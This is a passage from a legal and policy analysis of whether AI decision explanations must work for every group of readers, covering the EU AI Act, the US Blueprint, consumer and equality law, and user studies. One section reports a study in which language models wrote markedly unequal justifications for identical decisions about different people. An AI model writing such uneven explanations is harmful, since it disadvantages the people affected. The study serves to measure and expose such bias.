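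Older people are also scarce in these experiments. The average age was 32 in both the loan experiment and the study of AI-written texts, 34 in the house-price experiment and 43 in the mood-classifier experiment. In the mood-classifier experiment, age made no significant difference to how well people predicted what the program would do, but this again compared overall performance. Ahn and colleagues reserved one round of recruitment for people aged 55 and over, but their participants only ranked explanations, and did so in 2022.

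Their rankings do show that preferences depend on the situation as well as the reader. Overall, people preferred a complete list of the reasons for a decision, but for a refused loan, the most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a comparison with an approved applicant. A recruiter and a rejected applicant might therefore want different explanations even if they had the same education and knowledge of AI. Readers with sight loss might not be able to use a visual display at all.

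### Some explanations are worse before anyone reads them

All the experiments so far concern how different readers respond to an explanation. For example, 15 of 100 recruiters might misread the same "What if?" display. A separate problem arises when some groups get better explanations than others. A hiring tool might give Anna three specific reasons for rejecting her but give Aisha, who has the same qualifications, only one vague sentence. Aisha's explanation would be worse even if both were equally good readers.

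Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give a formal condition for avoiding the second problem:

P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b)

Here E is the explanation, x is the set of facts relevant to the decision, and a and b are two groups, such as men and women. The condition holds if people with the same relevant facts have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. A lender could violate it even while making equal decisions. In the survey's example, two otherwise identical applicants both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one because of that applicant's group.

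Meeting this condition would not solve the first problem. Popoola and Sheppard use "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations, and they stress that identical explanations don't guarantee it. They add that no existing fairness metric measures it, which seems right for metrics computed from a model's output. But Kalff and Simbeck measured it at least crudely by asking readers factual questions and comparing the scores by group.

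Veldanda's study of five language models is the best recent illustration of unequal texts. The models wrote 400 pairs of justifications for identical decisions in 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Veldanda compared each pair on eight automatic measures, such as length, number of distinct reasons and reading level, and found significant differences on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

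These p-values are much weaker evidence than they look. Veldanda measured the size of each difference, ignoring its direction, and tested whether the typical size was greater than zero. If one text has 100 words and the other 110, the difference counts as ten whichever person received the longer one. Almost any two separately written texts will differ a little, so the test would probably give a significant result even if each group got the better text half the time. A more informative benchmark than zero would be the difference between texts about two people from the same group.

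Veldanda also reports which groups fared worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Muslims received on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than Christians (p = 0.032). Women received about 17 more words and 1.25 more reasons than men. None of the reported differences between racial minorities and White people was significant. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The result for religion comes from only eight scenarios, each given to all five models, and Veldanda treats it with caution.

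The choice of model made a larger difference. With Qwen3 32B, the two texts in a pair differed by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. A rejected applicant who received the short version would have good reason to complain, whether or not the model tended to favour any group.

Simple instructions did little to help. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level. Both instructions sharply reduced differences in how much a model's explanation changed when the decision was reversed, but Veldanda points out that the explanations may simply have become equally generic.

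No people read these texts, so it is unknown whether the differences would make the decisions harder to understand. Shorter explanations with fewer reasons are not always harder to follow. In Kalff and Simbeck's study, managers answered fewer questions correctly after the dashboard gave them more information about how it ranked applicants.

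## Is it enough that an explanation works for the average reader?

Neither Article 13 nor the Blueprint specifies what share of readers must understand an explanation. Regulators and courts have usually settled similar questions about privacy notices, advertisements and chatbots with an average-reader test. Under this test, information is clear enough if an average member of its intended audience would understand it.

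Experiments usually report an average score, which can differ from a typical reader's score. An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters.

### One explanation, 100 recruiters and four rules

Suppose an employer has 100 recruiters who each decide alone whom to reject. The hiring tool's provider tests how many rankings the recruiters interpret correctly, first without an explanation and then with one.

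| Recruiters | Number | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Novices | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 62% | 71% |

The average with the explanation is (30 × 90 + 40 × 80 + 30 × 40) / 100, or 71%. Suppose also that a regulator considers 60% good enough. That threshold is arbitrary, but we need one to compare the rules.

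| Rule | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplied an explanation | Pass | Fail |
| The average score is above 60% | Pass (71%) | Pass (62%) |
| Every group scores above 60% | Fail (novices score 40%) | Fail (novices and intermediate recruiters score 50%) |
| The explanation leaves no group worse off | Fail (novices lose 10 points) | Not applicable |

The rule that the provider must supply an explanation is the easiest to check, but a provider could satisfy it with an explanation nobody understands. Article 13(1) requires more, because deployers must be able to interpret the output.

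The rule about the average score has a different defect. The tool passes it even without an explanation, because the experts' high scores make up for everyone else's low ones. No recruiter in the example scores the average of 71%, and a rejected applicant deals with only one of the 100 recruiters.

The average also depends on whom the employer employs. At another company with 10 experts, 20 intermediate recruiters and 70 novices, the same explanation would lower the average from 54% to 53%. The provider sells both companies the same product, so it would be odd if the explanation satisfied Article 13 at one and not the other only because their staff differ. Separate scores for novices, intermediate recruiters and experts are more useful because each customer can apply them to its own staff.

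The explanation in this example fails both rules about groups, but these rules can give different results. If the novices' score had risen from 50% to 55%, nobody would be worse off, but the novices would still misread almost half the rankings. If the explanation had distracted the experts and lowered their score from 90% to 85%, one group would be worse off, but the experts could still interpret the output well.

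The novices at 55% are the more serious problem under both texts, because both concern what people can understand, not how much an explanation has taught them. An explanation doesn't breach Article 13 or fall short of the Blueprint merely because experts gain nothing from it. It may well do both if it misleads novices, because their understanding is poor and the provider's own explanation has made it worse.

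Gains and losses still help identify what caused a problem. The ten-point loss shows that the explanation is harming novices, so the provider has a reason to change or remove it. But removing it would only bring them back to 50%, which is still below the threshold. Papers that report only the change in understanding, or say only that an explanation "significantly improved" it, therefore leave out the more important figure, which is the final level.

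### Privacy notices: the average member of the intended audience

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) state the average-reader test most plainly. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the European Data Protection Board replaced it. The GDPR requires companies to give people information in an "intelligible" form, which the Working Party took to mean that "an average member of the intended audience" should understand it.

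The Working Party reasons that a company knows something about the people whose data it collects and can use this to judge what they would probably understand. It can expect working professionals to understand more than children, for example. "Average" therefore means the average member of a particular audience, not of the whole population.

The test was originally stricter. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the draft guidelines required companies to find out how much the average member of their audience understood, and to check regularly that the information still suited the actual audience. The final version of April 2018 contains neither requirement. Companies unsure whether people will understand their information "can test" it, for instance with user panels or readability tests, or discuss it with consumer groups and regulators. A company can now meet the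 standard by making a sensible assumption about its readers without consulting them.

The guidelines make some allowance for readers below the average. If a company knows that vulnerable people use its services, including people who have difficulty accessing information, it should take their vulnerabilities into account. The Working Party links this to the company's general duty to assess what its audience is likely to understand.

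The guidelines are directly relevant to what an employer must tell a rejected applicant under the GDPR, because the requirement that information be "intelligible" applies to answers to individual requests as well as general privacy notices. The Court of Justice also relied on the word "intelligible" in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. But most of the Working Party's advice is about notices that a company writes once for everyone, not replies to one person.

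The guidelines best fit Article 13's instructions for use, because "intelligible" is close to "comprehensible to deployers" in paragraph 2. They fit paragraph 1 less well, because designing a system that people can interpret takes more than clear writing.

The Blueprint similarly expects a reading level appropriate for the audience, but it also expects developers to test explanations on people, which the Working Party's final guidelines only suggest. A provider that relied on its assumptions about the average recruiter might satisfy the Working Party but would fall short of the Blueprint.

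### Chatbots and deep fakes: two yardsticks in the same Act

The AI Act describes a typical reader in Article 50(1), not Article 13. Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how a provider should picture the average reader. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including foreseeable users it did not target. It then considers how well informed and attentive the average member of that group is. It must expect less of that person if the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and may expect more if only professionals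 can use the system.

One of the Commission's examples is close to the hiring tool. An internal AI assistant needs no notice if the employees who use it, for instance in human resources, are properly trained, AI literate and aware that they are using AI. A provider could not use this example to defend an explanation given to untrained recruiters. It is also much easier to recognise that a chatbot is a machine than to interpret a ranking of 200 applicants.

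The European Commission wants providers to use this exception sparingly, because it deprives people of information they would otherwise receive. Providers should rely on it only when there is almost no doubt that the average person would recognise the AI. They cannot rely on it if the system is open to the general public, including people with low AI literacy to whom its nature is less obvious. The provider must then give notice even if the average person would recognise the AI.

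The Commission rejects the average-person standard for deep fakes. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic "to a person". Under the guidelines, content may meet this test if it would mislead only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or people with lower AI literacy. A company could not defend an unlabelled deep fake by showing that most viewers recognised it as fake.

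The passage on deep fakes seems the closer comparison for the 30 novices, since it also concerns a foreseeable minority who come to believe something false. But it depends partly on the words "to a person", which do not appear in Article 13. Labelling a video also takes little effort and doesn't spoil the video for people who didn't need the label, whereas changing an explanation to help novices might make it worse for others.

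A provider could argue that if legislators had wanted a stricter standard than the average person in Article 13, they would have written one. A critic could reply that legislators mentioned a reasonably well-informed person in Article 50(1) but not in Article 13. Neither argument is strong, because Article 13 already specifies its own audience, deployers. The guidelines are not binding and do not cover Article 13, but the Commission's planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements could choose a standard.

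### The average consumer is not a statistic

The Commission took its reasonably well-informed person from EU consumer law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) prohibits unfair commercial practices and uses the average consumer as its benchmark for unfairness.

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) traces the average consumer to a 1979 judgment in which the Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to banning products and practices. That approach requires an assumption about how carefully people read. A common benchmark also lets courts in every member state judge practices by the same standard. The benchmark excludes the "very credulous or naïve" consumer, so a practice isn't unfair merely because it would mislead someone less careful than average.

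In 2024 the Court had to decide how rational the average consumer is. The Italian bank Compass Banca had offered personal loans together with insurance against unrelated risks, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer and fined the bank €4.7 million. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court whether the average consumer should be someone with ordinary human biases instead of a perfectly rational buyer.

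The Court kept its average-consumer benchmark but accepted that such biases can impair that consumer's decisions. But it must be established that the practice would materially distort a reasonable person's behaviour in the particular circumstances, and the mere possibility of bias isn't enough.

*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a legal commentary on the judgment, emphasises that the test is objective but not statistical. National judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react. The commentary argues that better data on behaviour can't settle this, because judges are partly deciding how much protection consumers *should* receive.

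In the example of the 100 recruiters, a court that used this test would therefore consider how a reasonably careful recruiter would read the explanation, not whether 71% was high enough. The intermediate recruiters probably fit that description best, and they improve from 50% to 80%, so the provider would probably win. The result would be harder to predict if the court concluded that even a careful recruiter could easily make the novices' mistake.

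Under Article 5 of the directive, a court judges a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on the average member of that group. If the provider markets its tool to small firms with no specialist recruiters, the relevant reader might be the average novice, who scores 40%.

The other adjustment protects vulnerable people whom the trader did not target. It applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. Courts then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The listed grounds do not include inexperience with ranking software, and the novices would be hard to class as credulous because it is not unusual to believe an official-looking screen at work.

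The legal scholar Bram Duivenvoorde concludes that, despite this exception, the directive in principle protects average consumers rather than more vulnerable ones. Other critics object that the law has shifted from protecting weak consumers towards protecting attentive ones.

Neither a recruiter using software at work nor a job applicant is a consumer, so the directive could influence Article 13 only by analogy. The analogy is plausible. Hinrichs and De Hert note that courts already apply the average-consumer standard outside this directive, including when they decide whether traders have made contract terms transparent. Whether a contract term is transparent is a question closer to whether an explanation is comprehensible than to whether an advertisement is unfair.

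### In US consumer law, misleading a significant minority can be enough

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices or conduct, according to its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). If a company targets a particular group, the agency considers a reasonable member of that group. For example, it judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and a supposed cure marketed to dying patients by how it would affect an ordinary patient in that position.

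The statement quotes a 1963 decision to explain why companies are not responsible for every misunderstanding. Even a scrupulously honest claim will mislead somebody. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, for example, but a bakery in the United States does not deceive anyone by selling its own pastry under that name. The agency also wanted to give companies and the public more certainty about how it would use its powers.

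This resembles the EU's average-consumer standard, but the FTC adds in an endnote that an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and that misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

The statement gives no percentage for a significant minority, but 30 recruiters out of 100 are clearly more than the few confused people in its pastry example. Their misreading must also be reasonable. Suppose the novices conclude from the "What if?" display that a language certificate moves any applicant up five places. That is a natural mistake for someone who doesn't know how such models work. Under the FTC's approach, the explanation might well be misleading even though the average recruiter understands it.

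The statement describes an older case in which a company sold a remedy for tiredness that worked only for the small minority whose tiredness came from an iron deficiency. The agency considered this limit important information for buyers. A provider would be making a comparable omission if it advertised its explanations as making rankings clear to every recruiter when its own test showed that they help 40 in 100 and mislead 30.

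The FTC's standard is a natural one to borrow for the Blueprint because both come from the US federal government, but it covers only part of what the Blueprint expects. A ban on deception forbids creating false beliefs but does not generally require anyone to create true ones. The novices misread half of the rankings without the explanation, and there might be no deception in that if the provider made no claims about the rankings. They misread another tenth with the explanation, and a ban on deception could address that increase. The Blueprint's expectation that people can understand and act on explanations covers both the original errors and the increase.

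The table compares how each yardstick would probably apply to the example if a court or regulator borrowed it.

| Yardstick | Imagined reader | Effect of the 30 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection guidelines | Average member of the intended audience | Probably none, unless the company knows they need extra help |
| Article 50(1) guidelines | Reasonably well-informed member of the foreseeable audience | They lower what the provider may expect of the average member |
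| Deep-fake guidelines | Anyone in the foreseeable audience | Misleading them may be enough |
| EU consumer law | Average consumer, or average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | Probably none, unless the provider targets novices |
| FTC statement | Reasonable member of the audience | Misleading them may be enough if their misreading is reasonable |

### The case for the average-reader test

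A provider has to know whether its system complies before selling it. That is hard if the explanation must work for every group, because there is no natural limit to the number of groups. Recruiters differ in experience, age, education, AI literacy and much else. Suppose a regulator tests 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck alone. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one group fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a provider with a good explanation would fail more often than not.

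This is a good reason to limit the number of groups and choose them in advance, but it doesn't require using only one. The average-reader standard is also uncertain. After *Compass Banca*, national judges have to decide for themselves how an average consumer would react, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect them to reach different conclusions about the role of bias. A published minimum score for three named groups of recruiters might be more predictable.

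A minimum score for each group doesn't require everyone to understand everything. That would rarely be feasible, since hardly any text is clear to everyone, and a provider that keeps simplifying an explanation for novices may remove details that experts need. In the example, a group could pass while misreading almost 40% of its rankings. The provider also can't argue that making the novices worse off was unavoidable, since they did better before it showed them the explanation.

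The most persuasive argument is about proportionality, which the Act invokes when it refers to an "appropriate" degree of transparency. If every recruiter reads 100 rankings, the explanation prevents 1,200 misreadings by intermediate recruiters and causes 300 by novices. Withdrawing it to protect the novices would produce 900 more misreadings overall, so an employer that cared only about the total should keep it.

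However, if only the experts and intermediate recruiters see the explanation, the average rises to 74%, higher than if everyone or nobody sees it, because the novices return to 50%. A rule based on average scores gives the provider no reason to look for this option once the average has reached 71%. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. With the explanation, novices make 1,800 of the 2,900 misreadings, or 62%, compared with 39% before. The applicants whose files novices handle don't benefit from better decisions about other people.

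### The case for looking at each group

The purpose of both texts is a reason to check whether an explanation works for each group of users, not only for the average user. All 100 recruiters in the example oversee the tool, and a novice who misreads the ranking can't use it appropriately, even if a colleague understands it.

One could argue that average understanding is enough because Article 13 regulates how the provider designs its product, not how each employee performs, and "deployers" are a class of customers. This is a fair objection to requiring that every individual understand the explanation. It is less convincing against requiring a minimum level of understanding in each large group, because a provider can design for novices without knowing them individually.

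Safety is an even stronger reason not to rely on the average reader, just as a ladder must hold more than the average customer's weight. People who misunderstand a privacy notice or an advertisement mostly risk their own interests or money, but a recruiter who misunderstands a ranking may reject a qualified applicant, who had no chance to read the explanation more carefully. Standards developed for people protecting themselves may therefore not protect third parties well enough.

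The comparison with a ladder is limited because a broken ladder can injure someone immediately, whereas a colleague may catch a recruiter's mistake before anyone receives a rejection. The average-reader test may be enough for an explanation of a minor feature, or where someone competent reviews every decision. It is much less suitable where each novice decides alone, as in the example.

The Working Party, the Commission's guidelines, EU consumer law and the FTC all start with a typical reader, but each makes some allowance for an audience or group that a company targets, knows about or could foresee. The AI Act's Recital 72 and Article 9(5) also take foreseeable users into account, and novices are foreseeable in ordinary personnel departments. Article 13 is therefore better read as requiring that each large, foreseeable group of overseers be able to interpret the output, with more tolerance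 for failures where the group is tiny or a misreading would do little harm. The Blueprint's focus on specific audiences supports the same approach.

The standard should be what a provider *should* have foreseen, not just what it knew. EU consumer law takes this approach when it refers to what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee". A company selling hiring software, for example, doesn't need an experiment to know that some recruiters are new to it. If only actual knowledge counted, providers could benefit from not testing their explanations. A provider that found that novices score 40% could no longer call their confusion unforeseeable, while a competitor that never tested could still try to.

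## Does it matter if the people not helped share a disability, a language or another protected trait?

A recruiter may be unable to use an explanation to interpret a ranking because she is new to ranking software, or because she is blind and the explanation is a chart. The blind recruiter can also invoke disability law, and her rights under it don't depend on whether Article 13 protects only the average reader.

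### Why blindness and inexperience have different legal effects

EU equality law protects people only on listed grounds, and AI literacy is not one of them. At work, one directive covers religion or belief, age, disability and sexual orientation, and another covers racial or ethnic origin, according to the European Commission's *Employment Equality Directive* page.

One reason to treat protected traits differently from inexperience is that training can often overcome inexperience but can't enable a blind person to see a chart. With a fixed list of protected traits, employers also know which differences they have to plan for.

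The distinction is somewhat artificial, though. De Falco (2025), in *The accessibility of workplaces*, describes how disability, once seen as a medical defect, came to be understood as a mismatch between a person's health and their surroundings. De Falco also warns that AI systems at work can create barriers for people who lack the knowledge to use them. On this view, the novice and the blind recruiter have similar problems, since a different explanation might help both, but the law protects only the blind recruiter. It can also treat two recruiters with the same test score differently if one misreads the display because of an intellectual disability and the other because nobody trained him.

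### The provider's duty to make high-risk systems accessible

Article 16(l) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems comply with accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives. Like Article 13, this duty applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

The first is *Directive (EU) 2016/2102*, which covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The second, Directive 2019/882 (the European Accessibility Act), covers certain products and services, mostly for consumers. Its first annex requires product information to be available through more than one sense, and instructions to include alternatives to any non-text content. Products that use colour to convey information must also convey it another way, and visual interfaces must work with assistive technology such as screen readers. If these rules cover the hiring tool, its "What if?" display can't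 be only a picture of red and green bars.

Sources disagree about which high-risk systems Article 16(l) of the AI Act requires to be accessible. According to the European Disability Forum's *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (2025), it covers all of them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* briefing, it covers only those that already fall within EU accessibility law, such as systems in self-service terminals, consumer banking or online shops. Under the narrower interpretation, a hiring tool that a private employer uses internally would probably be exempt, but the requirement might apply if the tool were built into a public hospital's application website.

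The narrow reading fits the words "in accordance with", since a system outside both directives arguably has no requirements to meet under them. But it would leave Article 16(l) with little effect on many Annex III uses. The Act's Recital 80 supports the broad reading. Its stated aim is "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies", and it calls for providers to build accessibility into the design. Since recitals guide interpretation, the broad reading seems slightly better. A cautious provider can avoid the dispute by designing to EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible digital products, which the European Disability Forum and Hogan Lovells recommend or cite as a benchmark.

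The European Accessibility Act also requires that information in consumer banking services, which include many consumer loans, be no more complex than level B2 (upper intermediate) on the Council of Europe's scale of language ability. A bank's explanation of a refused loan might have to meet that limit, although it isn't certain that a refusal counts as part of the service. The limit applies to the text, so a bank could comply without knowing how many borrowers understood the explanation. A plainer explanation would still help borrowers with limited German or French, whether or not they have a disability.

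### Indirect discrimination in three cases

Equality law already applies to employers, before the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect. Under the Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which member states have written into national law, "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The employer can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

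Employers have a separate duty of reasonable accommodation towards disabled people. They must make the adjustments an individual needs, unless the burden would be disproportionate.

**A blind recruiter gets only a chart.** Showing every recruiter the same chart is a neutral practice, but blind people can't read it, and no statistics are needed to prove that disadvantage. Explaining the ranking is a legitimate aim, though a chart alone is not necessary if a few lines of text would explain it as well. The employer will probably lose on this point and on reasonable accommodation, unless a text version is unusually hard to produce.

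The employer might reply that reading rankings is an essential part of the job and that she can't do it. The directive doesn't oblige employers to keep people who can't perform a job's essential functions, but it still requires reasonable accommodation, so the employer has to consider an alternative format first.

Having a colleague describe the chart would be a less satisfactory adjustment. According to LawEuro, a website that summarises case law, the Court of Justice has accepted that accommodation can include organisational measures, in one case shorter working hours. A colleague's help might therefore count, but if the recruiter alone decides whom to reject, she would depend on someone else's reading of the output she is supposed to oversee. Moving all AI-ranked vacancies to her colleagues would solve the oversight problem under the AI Act but harm her career.

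**A blind applicant gets a rejection letter with the chart pasted in as an image.** The directive covers recruitment as well as existing staff, so the same steps apply. Her disadvantage is that she can't find out why she was rejected or decide whether to contest it. An employer could argue that the letter came after the selection and did not affect it, but that seems weak where the letter is her means of challenging the selection. She can also rely on the GDPR, which requires information in an intelligible and easily accessible form. In either case, the employer may not know that she is blind until she asks for another version, but after that it has little excuse for refusing.

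**Older recruiters misread the display more often.** Suppose that 4 of an employer's 10 recruiters over 55 misread the "What if?" display, compared with 15 of 100 younger ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, but with only ten older recruiters its standard error is about 16 points:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 10 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.16

The gap could easily be due to chance. If 40 of 100 older recruiters had misread the display, the standard error would be about 6 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A provider with many customers could collect that much data, but a single recruiter who wants to sue usually can't.

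It isn't settled how much evidence a claimant needs. The directive lets member states allow statistics as proof. It also refers to a practice that "would put" people at a disadvantage, which suggests that a likely effect can be enough. The legal scholar Erica Howard considers whether claimants need evidence of actual group disadvantage to be one of the main questions about the definition. Common sense is enough to show that a chart puts a blind recruiter at a disadvantage, but not to show whether an explanation disadvantages older people, and experiments on explanations have included too few older people to tell.

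The person who misreads a display isn't always the one harmed. If the employer uses recruiters' error rates to decide on bonuses or dismissals, older recruiters suffer a disadvantage at work. If the only result is that they reject the wrong applicants, the harm falls on those applicants, who may be of any age. They have no age discrimination claim merely because an older recruiter handled their files.

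Even with good evidence of a gap, the employer could justify its design more easily than in the blind recruiter's case, because the directive's duty of reasonable accommodation covers disability but not age. A court would ask whether the employer's aim, perhaps a display that recruiters can read quickly, requires this design. If a plainer version closed the gap and worked as well for younger recruiters, the employer would struggle to show that the original was necessary.

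Equality law can cover low AI literacy in the same way. Novices can't claim discrimination just for being novices, but if most of them are over 55, an explanation that misleads novices may put older staff at a disadvantage. Language is not a listed ground either, but an explanation available only in German might disadvantage people of some ethnic origins. An employer could probably justify a German-only explanation for a recruiter whose job requires fluent German, but would find it harder to justify for someone applying to work in a warehouse.

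To find such gaps, a provider has to know which group each reader belongs to. Ages are easy to collect, but disability is health data, which the GDPR specially protects. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a is tied to the Act's rules on data sets, so it may not cover a study of how people read explanations. Asking disabled volunteers for consent is probably safer. The amendments also let equality bodies obtain documents that they need for their work from the authorities that enforce the Act. If a provider's file includes test results by age, an equality body could use them in a way that an individual recruiter could not.

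### US law: individual adjustments survive, federal action on group effects has shrunk

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for disabled employees and applicants, unless this would cause undue hardship. The blind recruiter could therefore ask for a text version in the US as well.

Other parts of the act require state and local governments, and businesses open to the public such as banks, to communicate effectively with disabled people. They can do this, for instance, by providing large print, braille or electronic text, and are exempt only where this would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. The federal regulation for governments requires communication with disabled people to be as effective as communication with others. If a bank refuses a blind person a loan, that person therefore has a fairly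 direct claim to an explanation they can read.

People with limited English have weaker rights. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin, and federal agencies long read this as requiring reasonable help with language. An executive order issued in 2000 built on that reading. President Trump revoked that order on 1 March 2025 through Executive Order 14224, which also made English the official language and directed the attorney general to withdraw the related guidance. The new order did not amend Title VI or forbid agencies to offer translations. Title VI never covered private employers without federal funding, so an applicant who couldn't read such an employer's English-only letter would have to argue national-origin discrimination under employment law.

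US lawyers call the nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination "disparate impact". In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against it. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' discrimination complaints, moved to close those based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. This mattered particularly for language, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations, so nobody else could easily take over enforcement from the federal government.

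Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have changed it, so workers can still sue over disparate impact, but they can expect little federal help. The 2025 orders also did not abolish the duties to accommodate disabled people and communicate effectively with them, which depend on individual needs, not group statistics.

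The relevant law for the older recruiters is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act in 2005, but an employer can defend itself by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing that the display was necessary, as EU law requires. At least two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the Act.

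Some states go further. Colorado's new AI law, for example, requires notices that people with disabilities or limited English can use.

The Blueprint does not rely on protected traits. The White House lists access for disabled users, suitable languages and a suitable reading level in one sentence, as parts of the same expectation. Someone who reads poorly but has no disability therefore has the same standing as a blind person, which equality law doesn't offer. Explanations should also be "demonstrably" accessible. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) repeats a more ambitious proposal that disabled people should be able to verify and override what an AI system does.

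### Researchers have hardly tested explanations on people with sight loss

Providers will find little research on whether AI explanations work for blind readers. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, that evaluated AI explanations with users. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. Its researchers found no sign that the impairments had biased the results, but those participants had rated the effect on their vision as moderate at most. Three studies discussed accessibility, mainly the use of colours that colour-blind people can tell apart.

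These studies most often used SHAP (33 studies) and LIME (30 studies). Both estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, and software usually presents their results as charts.

Peixoto and colleagues then built a web tool that predicts traffic flow and explains its predictions with simple and detailed versions of both methods. Six accessibility experts, some with sight loss, tried it first and mainly advised adding a written description to every chart. The researchers did so, and added keyboard navigation and sounds for the individual data points in the detailed SHAP chart.

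Ten people with sight loss signed up for the next session, but only three took an active part, two of them blind and one with low vision. All three thought the detailed explanations contained more information but the simple ones gave a better overall understanding. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts. Tables were hard to picture even when a screen reader read out the row headings. One participant found the detailed SHAP explanation difficult even with its description.

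Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few to generalise from. The session was also a discussion without factual questions, so it shows which explanations the participants found clearer, not which they understood correctly. The written description of the simple LIME chart explains that a higher bar means more influence, but doesn't mention which factor had the highest bar. The detailed version's description gives the numbers, 1,779 for how busy the road was and 1,336 for speed. The simple text may have been easier to follow partly because it contained less information.

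### An accessible format is not the same as equal understanding

One participant said the information was readable but its significance was often unclear to someone who is completely blind. An accessibility check could easily miss this problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes ways to verify each of the Act's requirements, and for accessibility it would check that a system supports assistive technologies. A chart description that a screen reader can read aloud would pass that check even if it left out the result.

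The European Accessibility Act goes somewhat further, because products within its scope must have features that let disabled people "understand and control" them. But it sets no minimum score for understanding. The US rule that communication must be as effective for disabled people as for others sets no minimum either, because it only compares the two groups. If 40% of sighted people understand a state agency's rejection letter, a braille copy that 40% of blind people understand is equally effective. The agency has then met its obligations to blind readers under disability law, even though most of them still don't know why it turned them down.

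## Can tailored explanations or trained users satisfy the requirements?

A provider whose "What if?" display misleads 15 recruiters in 100 can change the display, rely on employers to train those recruiters, or restrict who should use it. An employer can also have someone who understands the ranking explain it to the others. All four remedies can work for recruiters, because employers choose and train their own staff, but fewer can help a rejected applicant.

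### More explanation doesn't reliably correct a misreading

The provider is responsible for changing the display, since Article 13(1) requires it to design the system with an appropriate type and degree of transparency. The Blueprint supports this remedy more directly because it calls for explanations tailored to each audience. Before either text was published, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) argued in *TED* that it seemed impossible to produce a single meaningful explanation without knowing anything about the reader. An equation might suit a statistician but not a loan applicant.

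A provider can partly avoid this problem by arranging the explanation in layers. A recruiter would first see one sentence, such as "This applicant ranks ninth mainly because a language certificate is missing", and could then open a chart or a full list of factors. This would give novices a short explanation without withholding detail from experts.

The evidence on extra layers and formats is mixed. When Truss and colleagues added AI-written texts to charts, people rated their own understanding higher in all seven scenarios, but the researchers did not test whether people understood more. In a study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, people understood an AI system better with a conversational interface than with a dashboard of explanations.

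Extra explanations may help less when readers have already misread one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decisions on credit card limits. The participants generally understood what each explanation contained, but when they looked for something it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some saw a curve showing how the prediction changes with one fact about the applicant and took it as evidence of how important that fact was. More explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes.

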